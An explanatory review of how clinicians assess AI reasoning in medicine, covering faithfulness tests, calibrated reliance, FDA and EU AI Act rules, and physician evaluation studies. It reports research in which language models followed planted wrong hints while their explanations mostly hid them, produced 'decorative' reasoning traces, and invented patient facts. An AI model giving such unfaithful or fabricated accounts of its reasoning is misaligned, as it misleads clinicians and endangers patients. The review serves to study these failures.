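# How clinicians judge AI reasoning explanations and decide how far to trust them

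## What the clinician sees and what well-placed trust means

Medical AI systems propose diagnoses, estimate risks and recommend tests or treatments. Many now give reasons with their answers, such as a written argument, a list of alternatives, a coloured overlay on a scan or a link to a guideline. The term *displayed reasoning* covers all of these, however the software produced them. The clinician still makes the decision, so the value of the reasons depends on how she uses them, and in particular on whether they help her tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

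### One patient, eight displays

In an invented case, a man of 46 has had attacks of pounding headache, sweating and a racing heart for three months, and his blood pressure in the clinic is 178/104. An AI system that reads his notes proposes pheochromocytoma, a tumour of the adrenal gland that releases adrenaline-like hormones. It recommends a blood test for metanephrines, the breakdown products of those hormones. Its stated reasons are that the three symptoms come together in bursts and that his blood pressure is high. The system could present this same answer to the clinician in quite different forms.

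| Display | What it might hold for this patient | What the clinician can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer with a confidence figure | "Pheochromocytoma, 82%" | Nothing beyond the answer itself |
| Heat map | His CT scan, with colour over the regions that, by the software's calculation, most affected the output | Whether the colour lies over the adrenal gland or over something irrelevant |
| Similar past cases | Five earlier patients with attacks like his, and their final diagnoses | Whether they resemble him in the ways that matter |
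| Ranked differential diagnosis | Pheochromocytoma, panic disorder, overactive thyroid, in order of likelihood | Whether a diagnosis is missing or out of place |
| Post-hoc prose | A paragraph that a model writes after the answer, to account for it | The facts against his notes, and the steps against medical knowledge |
| Reasoning trace | The step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer | The same, and which alternatives the text raises and drops |
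| Trace summary | A few sentences that condense the trace | Only what the summary keeps |
| Claims linked to sources | The advice to test, with a link to a guideline passage | Whether the passage exists and supports the advice |

Some AI systems show clinicians both their reasoning and their sources. Zohny, in *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?*, describes AMIE, a Google research system in which one component talks to the patient and a second works out the diagnosis and care plan. AMIE shows its step-by-step analysis and attaches guideline references to its recommendations. In a case of suspected pheochromocytoma, it cited a guideline from NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, and a page of the reference work BMJ Best Practice. Zohny distinguishes this "reasoning transparency" from mechanistic transparency, or insight into the model's internal processing,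 which AMIE's trace does not provide.

A reasoning trace and a post-hoc explanation can look identical on the screen, but only the trace can shape the answer, because the model writes it first. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. However, the way models learn to write traces does not guarantee that a given trace did shape its answer. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods. Developers may simply instruct a model to write out intermediate steps, or train it on worked examples from medical experts or a stronger model. They may also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to a score for its output. Some of these scores take into account the coherence of the reasoning, while others depend only on whether the final answer is correct and so do not directly reward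 true steps.

### A correct answer, sound reasoning, faithful reasoning

Readers easily confuse three properties. An answer is *correct* if the man has the tumour. Reasoning is *sound* if the stated facts are true and the steps support the conclusion. Reasoning is *faithful* if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

Suppose the man's referral letter ended with the words "query pheochromocytoma", and the model's answer came from those two words. The explanation on the screen mentions only the headaches, the sweating, the heart rate and the blood pressure. These findings are true and support the diagnosis, so the reasoning is sound, but it is not faithful because it omits what led the model to its answer. The omission does no harm in this case, but when the next referral letter contains a bad guess, the software may well produce an equally persuasive argument for it.

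Sometimes an explanation is faithful but the model's reasoning is bad. For example, an image model labels a chest X-ray as showing a collapsed lung, and the heat map highlights the drain that a surgeon inserted to treat the collapse. If the map is accurate, the model has recognised the treatment and might miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient.

A clinician can check an explanation's soundness against the patient's record and her own knowledge, but checking its faithfulness requires tests on the model itself, such as changing one piece of the input and seeing whether the answer changes. Zohny cites work by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that models may use cues their written reasoning never mentions, and concludes that AMIE's guideline references may deserve more weight than its appearance of deliberation. That seems right for a clinician at the bedside, who can check a reference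 even if the reasoning around it is a reconstruction. Zohny adds, fairly, that doctors too often act on intuition and construct their reasons afterwards, though a hospital can judge a colleague by training records and years of shared work.

### Right and wrong answers, right and wrong reasons

Soundness and correctness tend to go together, but not reliably, and four combinations are possible.

In the easiest case, the AI is right for good reasons. It states the man's symptoms correctly, its steps lead to the blood test, and the test points to the tumour. The clinician should compare the stated facts with her notes and then follow the advice.

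Suppose the AI correctly names the same tumour, but bases its answer partly on a sister who had it too, when the man has no sister. The reasoning is unsound, but the clinician should still order the test because the symptoms alone justify it. She should keep the sister out of the record, since an invented family history can do harm later, for instance by sending healthy relatives for genetic tests. She has also learned that this system can make up facts, which she should remember when an answer is harder to confirm.

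Sound reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer, because medical inference is probabilistic. Ren and colleagues describe clinical reasoning as a cycle in which clinicians propose diagnoses from the first findings (abduction), work out what each would predict and which test would tell them apart (deduction), and weigh the evidence as it accumulates (induction). The AI's argument about this man has only reached the first stage. His attacks could come from an over-the-counter decongestant that his record doesn't mention. In that case he has no tumour, even though every stated fact is true and the suspicion was reasonable. The right response is to treat the diagnosis as a hypothesis by ordering the test, asking the patient what the record might be missing, and holding off on treatment until the results are in.

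The remaining combination is a wrong answer with unsound reasoning. A woman of 70 has chest pain. The AI proposes acid reflux, citing a normal electrocardiogram, but the report in her record describes changes that suggest a poor blood supply to the heart. The clinician should override the advice and act on the report. The displayed reasoning was useful here because "acid reflux, 82%" alone would not have revealed the mistake about the electrocardiogram.

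In practice, the clinician does not know which of the four combinations of answer and reasoning she is facing. She has to estimate from the reasoning whether the answer is right, and how much the reasoning helps depends on how often each combination occurs. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its reasoning is sound for 72 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. If she judges soundness perfectly, she will find sound reasoning in 84 cases, and the answer will be right in 72 of those, or 86%. That is only slightly better than the 80% she could assume without reading the reasoning. She will find unsound reasoning in the other 16 cases, and the answer will be right in only 8 of them. On these invented figures, finding an error should lower her trust much more than finding none should raise it. Reading the reasoning would be far more useful if the system's wrong answers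 usually came with visible mistakes.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust* is a clinician's belief or attitude about how dependable the AI is, and researchers usually measure it by asking her. *Reliance* is what she does with the advice, and they measure it by recording whether she follows or overrides it. A questionnaire about trust is poor evidence about decisions because a clinician's reliance doesn't always match her trust. A tired doctor on a night shift may think poorly of a tool but accept its suggestion because she has no time to do otherwise. Another may think highly of the tool but override it because the patient has told her something the software never received.

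Well-placed trust, in terms of behaviour, is *calibrated reliance*, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. How often a clinician follows the AI does not show which of these she is doing. Suppose the system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two doctors each follow it 80 times. The first follows 76 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. The second follows 64 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, which is what she would achieve on average by choosing 80 cases at random. Only the first doctor can tell good advice from bad, and a study can detect this only if it separates the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong.

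"Calibrated" can also describe the confidence figure. A figure of 82% is calibrated if about 82 of every 100 answers that carry it are correct. A model can meet that standard while its readers rely on it badly.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, is only one cause of over-reliance. A doctor who checks every step of the pheochromocytoma argument, finds it reasonable and treats a tumour that isn't there has over-relied without being careless. Automation bias can also make a clinician fail to act because the software did not prompt her. Displayed reasoning is of little help then, since software that raises no concern usually doesn't explain why.

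### Why the reasons are shown

Developers show reasons partly because clinicians are reluctant to act on an unexplained recommendation, and partly because doing so can affect how their software is regulated. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, software must meet four criteria. The fourth is that its purpose must include enabling a health professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not "rely primarily" on them. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation of the criteria. It is final guidance, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance is not binding, but the criteria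 are already law.

FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the inputs, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and what is known or missing for the individual patient. In one FDA example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion even though its maker discloses that the algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It fails because the clinician cannot see which inputs it used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation. Software for urgent decisions also fails, because clinicians lack time to review the basis for its recommendations. FDA explains this by automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and expects that bias to increase under time pressure.

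Software that analyses medical images or supports patients instead of professionals remains a device however well it explains its output, so a heat map on the man's CT scan could not exempt the product. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) recounts that the 2022 guidance reserved the exemption for software that offered a list of options. FDA now says that it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. A clinician may therefore see one diagnosis with its reasons where she would previously have seen several to compare.

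In the European Union, giving reasons can be a legal duty and does not exempt a system from regulation. The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices. *Article 13* of the Act requires providers to make these systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system’s output and use it appropriately"; a deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not require every system to give reasons for every answer. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its recommendations.

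Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, set a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, lists medical devices in the second group. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The position could change again, because a Commission proposal of December 2025, described in Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), would make device law the primary framework.

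Both regulators know about automation bias, but both still rely heavily on informed clinicians to judge the advice for themselves. FDA is more explicit, holding that a clinician who has the basis of a recommendation and enough time can review it independently and will not rely mainly on the software. The agency adds that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, but it does not ask them to show that clinicians catch wrong recommendations. Independent review can fail because the display leaves out the real basis of the answer, because the clinician does not notice that the reasons are unsound, or because she notices and follows the advice anyway. Experiments can test FDA's assumption by giving clinicians the same AI answers with and without the reasons and counting how often they follow the right answers and override the wrong ones.

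## What displayed reasoning can reveal about the answer

An AI's stated reasons can help a clinician judge its answer by exposing a mistake she can check, such as a misreported electrocardiogram. If she finds no mistake, a good argument may still be a sign that the answer is right, but only if good arguments accompany right answers more often than wrong ones.

### Mistakes the reader can check

Reasons expose mistakes best when the reader has something to compare them with. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants judged claims using an AI and a set of evidence documents. Those who also saw the AI's explanations commented that mismatches between explanation and evidence helped them, and one reported being able to "spot errors in the AI's logic". *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier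 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and reports a compatible finding, that most of the explanations' potential benefit came from helping people use information already in the case, and less from what the explanations conveyed by themselves.

In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) had medical experts write reference reasoning for 500 questions. One question describes a 62-year-old man who develops a fever, a purulent cough and a new shadow on his chest X-ray a week after entering hospital with a stroke. The language model Llama-3.3-70B named *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the likely cause, but the reference answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*. The model got two of the three reference steps right, identifying a bacterial infection and then a hospital-acquired pneumonia, and went wrong only in choosing the organism.

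The written reasoning is useful here because it reduces the clinician's task to identifying which organism most often causes early hospital-acquired pneumonia in a patient who is not on a ventilator. She still has to know the answer or look it up. The model also called a white-cell count of 8,900 "slightly elevated", although that is normal for an adult. She could easily catch that error, but correcting it would not lead her to the right organism.

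### When a convincing argument is evidence

Clinicians can often follow an argument but not verify its deciding step. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) treats such readers as the realistic audience for AI explanations, since people who can work out the answer alone do not need them. Readers who cannot verify the step have to go by how convincing the argument seems. By Bayes' rule, a convincing argument is evidence for the answer only if the AI is more likely to produce one when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

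Let *r* be the share of the AI's answers that are right. Let *a* be the share of right answers that come with convincing reasons, and *b* the share of wrong answers that do. Of all the answers, a fraction *a* × *r* are right and convincingly argued, and a fraction *b* × (1 − *r*) are wrong and convincingly argued. The chance that a convincingly argued answer is right is therefore:

*a* × *r* / (*a* × *r* + *b* × (1 − *r*))

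A convincing explanation is evidence for the answer only if right answers are more likely than wrong ones to come with one. If the probability of a convincing explanation is *a* for right answers and *b* for wrong ones, the reader should multiply the odds that the answer is right by *a*/*b*.

Suppose an AI is right 73% of the time. If it gives convincing reasons for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, an answer with convincing reasons still has a 73% chance of being right. If it instead gives convincing reasons for only 60% of its wrong answers, then out of 1,000 cases, 657 right answers and 162 wrong ones come with convincing reasons, while 73 right answers and 108 wrong ones do not. An answer with convincing reasons then has about an 80% chance of being right, compared with about 40% for an answer without them.

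| Reasons | Right answers | Wrong answers | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 657 | 162 | 80% |
| Unconvincing | 73 | 108 | 40% |

A convincing argument raises the chance that the answer is correct by only seven percentage points, while an unconvincing one lowers it by 33. Even so, a clinician who overrode all 181 answers with unconvincing arguments would improve accuracy only if her own judgement were right in more than 73 of those cases.

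For a convincing argument to raise the chance that an answer is right from 73% to 95%, right answers would have to be about seven times as likely as wrong answers to come with one. If 90% of right answers had convincing arguments, only about 13% of wrong answers could have them.

Some explanations come close to the useless case. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. Participants without AI experience who read text explanations switched from a wrong choice to the AI's right one 76.7% of the time, and from a right choice to the AI's wrong one 73.3% of the time. If switching meant they found the reasons convincing, *a*/*b* would be about 1.05, and a convincing argument would move the 73% in the example to 74%. Switching is an imperfect measure of this because the suggestion alone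 can persuade people.

The values of *a* and *b* depend on the reader as well as the software. An experienced specialist who spots more of the bad arguments has a lower *b*. A reader who overestimates the gap between *a* and *b* will trust the AI too much. An experiment with medical students has measured the extent to which people read too much into explanations.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that medical reasoning is easy to overrate. Experts compared the reasoning of 12 language models with reference steps and gave the models average scores between 0.45 and 0.76 out of 1. When another language model judged the same reasoning without the reference steps, the averages were between 0.82 and 0.91, and its scores for individual questions correlated weakly with the experts' (0.01 to 0.27). With the reference steps, the correlations rose to between 0.68 and 0.87. The judge was a model,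 but clinicians reading outside their own field also lack reference steps, so they may overrate reasoning too.

### How researchers test faithfulness

If a model can argue equally well for whatever answer it has already reached, *a* and *b* will be close. Faithfulness tests are relevant here because they check whether the stated reasons influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements for a faithful account: each stated step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning and not on something else, and the account must include every factor that mattered. The paper adds soundness, but not as a strict requirement.

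The most direct method is to remove or alter a reason and run the model again. For example, researchers could delete the sweating from the notes of the man with suspected pheochromocytoma. If the model gives the same diagnosis, the sweating may not have mattered, or the headaches and racing heart may have been enough without it. Researchers can also edit the reasoning trace and let the model continue from there. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer could be a reaction to the strange text.

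Another method is to plant a hint, like "query pheochromocytoma" in the man's referral letter. If the hint changes the answer but the displayed reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is missing something that affected the answer. However, reasoning that mentions the hint may still omit other influences.

Researchers can also check consistency by repeating or rewording a question and comparing the answers and reasons, or by looking for contradictions within a single trace. For example, if a model calculates one side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct value of 13 without comment, the written steps can't have produced its final answer. Consistency is much weaker evidence that the steps did produce the answer, because a model can give the same rationalisation every time. With access to the model's internals, researchers can disable the activity associated with a step and see whether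 the answer changes, but this takes a lot of resources and is hard to apply to large models.

### What the tests find in medical models

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six language models, including the small commercial model GPT-4o-mini and Google's medical model MedGemma, on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered the question and cited the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted the mentions of one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted.

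One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini inferred DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone. Deleting the heart defect from the question changed its answer, but deleting the jaw and palate findings did not. The score also counts "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" as concepts that mattered, but these are the model's conclusions rather than findings in the case, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

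Bolla and colleagues argue that accuracy, consistency and consensus are all misleading signs of faithfulness:

- **Accuracy.** Deleting a cited concept changed the answer 21.2% of the time when the original answer was correct and 39.8% of the time when it was incorrect.
- **Consistency.** The more often a model gave the same answer over ten repetitions, the less its answer depended on the cited concepts (a correlation of −0.466).
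- **Consensus.** Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers on average, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%.

Models may reach correct answers through learned shortcuts rather than the reasoning they display. A model that has memorised the rule that sudden confusion in an elderly patient means delirium will often be right, will give the same answer when asked again, and will agree with other models that learned the same rule. Any other evidence it cites may have had no effect on its answer.

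That is plausible, but these numbers have other possible explanations. A straightforward case often contains several findings that each point to the right diagnosis, so deleting one changes nothing even if the model used them all. The deletions did matter least on the questions that most models answered correctly. An unstable answer may also change by chance when the researchers ask again, and the score does not correct for that. Part of the disagreement between models may come from wording, since a single model's own lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% between runs. The study gives good grounds for testing the reasons themselves instead of relying on accuracy, consistency or consensus, but it does not establish that correct answers have less faithful reasons than incorrect ones.

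*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions of the same kind. Blanking out a single reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. These removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, but each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers.

Their hint test is more worrying. They added a line to the prompt that named a wrong option as the correct answer, and the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint 51% of the time, and those of the other two models almost never did. A flat statement that "the correct answer is option B" is close to an instruction, so a tentative diagnosis in a referral letter might have less effect. Still, most of these explanations would have given a clinician no sign of the hint. Claude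 also followed 80% of the wrong hints, so acknowledging them did not protect it.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details in exam questions and examined both the reasoning trace and the answer. When they replaced "acute" with "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose traces they could read, the trace did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of such edits. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the edits and found that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them. The unchanged answers were therefore usually acceptable, but the traces did not show that the models had considered the new facts.

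Xu and colleagues cut, reordered and altered the traces of 14 models, and the median change in accuracy was about zero. For nine of the models, median accuracy was about the same or higher when they answered without writing a trace. The researchers call such traces "decorative", meaning they do not drive the answer. However, most of the models were small, and all the questions were multiple-choice. Barez and colleagues report that some researchers think models need their written steps for harder problems, so whether a trace is decorative may depend on how hard the question is.

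Barez and colleagues describe earlier work on general-purpose models. In 2023, Turpin and co-workers arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, and gave reasons that never mentioned it. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on their newer models, which followed the pattern only 1% to 2% of the time. That weakness seems to have faded, but the problem with explicit hints remains. Newer models have since replaced many of those in all these studies, so the exact rates may not apply to them.

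Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests don't distinguish unfaithful reasons from incomplete ones, since a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. They took traces that had failed a hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those traces had affected the answers despite omitting the hint. They also had the models write many traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts in nearly 90% of cases, though two others stayed below half. The models left most hints in the form of metadata or visual marks unmentioned, however many traces they wrote.

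These were small models answering non-medical questions, but the distinction between unfaithful and incomplete explanations is fair. It matters less to a clinician, who normally reads one explanation rather than 16. If that explanation omits the hint that decided the answer, she doesn't learn about the hint, whichever term applies.

### Whether unfaithful reasons are still useful

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning cannot support oversight without evidence that it reflects how the model reached its answer. If a model relied on a spurious correlation and then wrote a textbook argument, a clinician who approved the argument would not have checked the correlation. They worry that developers overlook this. Of 35 medical AI papers from 2024 and 2025 that used written reasoning, they classed 14 as depending on it to be a true account of how the model worked. They still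 consider written reasoning useful for communication and for monitoring models for misbehaviour.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, take the opposite view. Like Zohny, they point out that doctors rely on human reasons even though these are often reconstructions too. On this view, a clinician can assess the AI's argument on its merits, as she would a colleague's. If the man's symptoms justify a metanephrine test, they do so regardless of how the model arrived at the suggestion.

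Barez and colleagues reply that people can check human experts against other evidence, such as official documents and licensing, while users of AI often accept its reasoning without any such check. They add that training can teach a model to conceal its aims, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. Their first point is weaker at the bedside, where the clinician can check the reasoning against the patient's record, but it applies fully if she is too busy to open the record.

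Much of the disagreement depends on what the clinician is trying to decide. To judge one recommendation for one patient, she mainly needs to know whether the argument is sound, but to predict how the system will behave with the next patient, she needs to know what determines its answers. Hatherley and colleagues concede this with the example of a manager who rejects a proposal, citing lack of money, when he really fears for his own position. Lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money would not change his mind. The same problem arises if the AI took its diagnosis from the referral letter but displays a different argument for it.

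Faithfulness also does not determine whether *a* is greater than *b*. An unfaithful argument can still be evidence for the answer, because the patient's findings usually make it easier to write a convincing case for the right diagnosis than for a wrong one. A model may also faithfully report reasoning that convinces everyone and is wrong. Xu and colleagues accept that a decorative trace might help a reader audit the answer, but they did not test this. Measuring the difference between *a* and *b* requires a study that records how convincing readers find the reasons for right and wrong answers.

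Each view leaves some errors uncaught. A clinician who judges only the argument will miss a wrong answer that came from a bad guess in the referral letter if the model supports it with true and relevant findings. She will also miss a shortcut that happens to give the right answer in this case. Testing for faithfulness might reveal both, but it would not catch a factual error that the explanation faithfully states, such as the wrong organism for hospital-acquired pneumonia. Neither check would reveal the over-the-counter decongestant that the man never mentioned.

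## What clinicians look for when they judge AI reasoning

A convincing argument for a wrong answer does harm only if the clinician's checks miss the error. Interviews and rating studies show fairly well what clinicians check, but much less well whether those checks distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The most detailed account is *Do I Trust the AI?* by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Xu, Gao and colleagues who studied decorative traces. For each of nine cases, six general-purpose language models and three physicians questioned a simulated patient, requested test results, and recorded a diagnosis, their reasoning and a treatment plan. Eleven physicians then read these analyses and explained what made some better than others. The researchers condensed the comments into seven criteria, which 37 other physicians used to score and rank the analyses.

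In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) divided 315 cases among three US physicians, who compared two reasoning traces for each case. Both traces came from OpenAI's o3. For one trace, the model was "agentic", meaning that it could search the literature, analyse images and run clinical calculators, and the trace showed these steps. The physicians preferred the agentic trace in 265 cases and rejected it in 50, and the researchers sorted the physicians' reasons.

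### From her own hypothesis to the sources

A clinician usually has a diagnosis in mind before she reads the AI's. A physician and medical educator, writing in NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*, describes the "illness scripts" that doctors build up over years, which cover what a disease looks like, who gets it and how it progresses. A doctor matches the patient to a script almost without thinking, which frees her to notice details that don't fit. She can read an AI's argument in the same way. In the interviews reported in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior neonatal doctor preferred one kind of explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Another senior doctor said a plausible explanation would make them rethink. Comparing the AI's reasoning with her own hypothesis is a sensible first check, but it cannot catch a mistake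 that she and the AI share, and they are likely to share some because both work from the same notes.

Clinicians next check whether the stated facts are true of this patient. In Yan and colleagues' study, physicians preferred 265 traces, and for 69 of these their main reason for trust was that the trace pointed to the relevant part of an image. In 10 of the 50 traces they rejected, the model had missed something in the image or described something that wasn't there. Physicians also notice facts that the model never collected. An evaluator in Xu, Wu and colleagues' study complained that a model had diagnosed tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests.

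Physicians want both an AI's argument and the questions it asks beforehand to be coherent. Physicians interviewed by Xu, Wu and colleagues wanted each question to narrow down the possible diagnoses, and they disliked questioning that looked like guesswork. Evaluators also saw models repeat questions or focus too heavily on one test result. In Yan and colleagues' study, going round in circles was the most common reason for rejecting a trace (21 of 50). However, incoherent reasoning can still accompany a correct diagnosis. In a rare neurological case that most of the models and physicians failed to diagnose, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right diagnosis but gave disjointed reasoning that did not support it.

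A coherent argument may still omit a diagnosis that deserved consideration. In the study by Xu, Wu and colleagues, physicians looked for secondary diagnoses, complications and necessary alternatives. Averaged across models and physicians, scores were lowest on this criterion. Listing alternatives does not necessarily solve the problem. LMU München's *Medizinische Diagnosen*, a press release about an experiment with radiologists by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, explains that a list can seem complete and so discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses.

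Clinicians then ask whether they could safely carry out the plan. In one of Yan and colleagues' cases, a 24-year-old woman had palpitations, a regular pulse of 194 and poorly controlled asthma. Without its tools, o3 identified the type of fast rhythm and recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. The agentic version also started with adenosine, but after checking her history it found a guideline warning against the drug in asthma and switched to verapamil, the reference answer. The facts in o3's argument without tools were all correct, but it left out the asthma that made the plan dangerous, so a clinician who checked only those facts would have missed the problem.

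Xu, Wu and colleagues' evaluators caught similar problems. One objected to large volumes of fluid for a patient whose kidneys had failed after heart failure, because a weak heart cannot cope with them. Another objected to high-dose diuretics for a severely malnourished patient with tuberculosis. The concern with action also appears in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026), which re-analysed Dutch interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output within their existing work, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures.

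In Yan and colleagues' study, physicians most often trusted a reasoning trace because the model had searched for and cited literature or guidelines. This was the main reason for 119 of the 265 preferred traces. However, physicians made 15 of the 50 rejections because the model had misapplied evidence it found. To catch that error, a reader has to compare the source with the patient's case, which takes longer than noticing a citation.

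### How physicians weigh the criteria

The physicians whom Xu, Wu and colleagues interviewed tended to care most about whether the diagnosis was correct. One said that even the clearest line of questioning is no help if the diagnosis is wrong. The rankings by the other 37 physicians suggest broader priorities. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted an analysis's rank from its seven scores. A larger weight in the table means that an extra point on that criterion moved an analysis further up the predicted ranking.

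| Criterion | What the physician judges | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical acceptability | Whether she could act on the analysis in practice, given its coherence, feasibility and risks | 0.58 |
| Logic of the inquiry | Whether the questions were relevant and narrowed the possibilities | 0.44 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | Whether the diagnosis was right | 0.36 |
| Soundness of the reasoning | Whether the evidence and medical knowledge supported the steps | 0.33 |
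| Treatment coverage | Whether the plan dealt with complications and follow-up | 0.26 |
| Diagnostic coverage | Whether the analysis included other conditions and alternatives | 0.23 |
| Treatment appropriateness | Whether the plan followed accepted practice | 0.18 |

The order of the rows is less certain than it looks. Clinical acceptability is close to an overall verdict, so it should predict the ranking well. Scores for accuracy and reasoning were correlated (0.76), so their effects are hard to separate. The gap between the weights for the logic of the inquiry and accuracy is about the size of its margin of error. Still, the weights support the conclusion that physicians gave considerable credit for how an analysis reached its diagnosis, beyond the credit they gave for a correct diagnosis.

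Xu, Wu and colleagues combined the weighted scores into a measure of how capable each model seemed to physicians. They compared it with the model's accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark of real clinical cases, counting an answer as right only if the model's first diagnosis was correct. More accurate models generally seemed more capable, but at the top of the scale, further gains in accuracy raised perceived capability less. With only six models, the evidence for this levelling off is weak.

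To find out what the benchmark neglected, the researchers took each criterion in turn, shuffled its scores among the models 10,000 times, and counted how often the physicians' ranking moved close to the benchmark's. This happened 8,065 times for clinical acceptability, 7,143 for the logic of the inquiry and 3,858 for treatment coverage, but only 147 times for diagnostic accuracy. Much of the disagreement therefore came from things that physicians cared about but the benchmark, which marks only the diagnosis, did not score.

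The evaluators had reference answers on the screen beside each analysis, so the study shows what physicians value in an analysis when they can look up the correct diagnosis. Neither comparison shows that they can recognise a right answer without a reference. A clinician at work has no reference answer, so she may have to infer accuracy from the other criteria.

### Ratings of hypothetical systems

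Some studies ask people to rate AI systems from a description, without showing them the AI's answers. University of Michigan's *The algorithm will see you now?* describes one in which US adults were significantly more likely to trust and choose medical AI when the scenario gave it better performance, FDA approval, national and local certification, a clinician's presence or representative data. It is sensible to care about representative data, since an accuracy figure means little to someone who doesn't know which patients it came from.

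Approval and certification influence clinicians' trust, which fits Mingels and Penders' finding that clinicians largely leave trust and accountability to institutions. A single doctor can check an AI's argument against the patient's notes but can't validate the software, so it is reasonable for her to care whether others have. Her colleagues' agreement is useful evidence if they have tested the system, but much less useful if they are relying on one another.

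Ratings of this kind can show which features people consider important and help a hospital anticipate objections to a new system, but they cannot show what clinicians would do with its advice. Someone who reads that a system performs well has not seen it make a mistake, and is not treating a patient, working through a queue or responsible for the result. More fundamentally, people are rating the system as a whole, not individual recommendations that could be right or wrong, so these ratings cannot be used to measure over-reliance or under-reliance.

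Correlations within a questionnaire also don't show which factor influences the other. *How Can Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Trust and Transparency in Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that people who knew more about how AI reasons also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.48), and infers that knowledge produces trust. But people who already trust AI may take more interest in it and so learn more about it. The paper acknowledges that its respondents may have been unusually interested in AI and that it measured perceived usability, not use in practice.

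### Do higher ratings go with better answers?

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' ratings of answers to real clinical questions with the quality of the answers' citations, which can be checked. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital each supplied ten treatment dilemmas from their own practice. For the first five dilemmas, each physician questioned three models and rated the answers, knowing which model had written each one. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and OpenEvidence, which specialises in medicine. For each of the other five, researchers prepared four answers in a uniform format, three with the models and one by searching the literature by hand. The physicians rated these without knowing their source.

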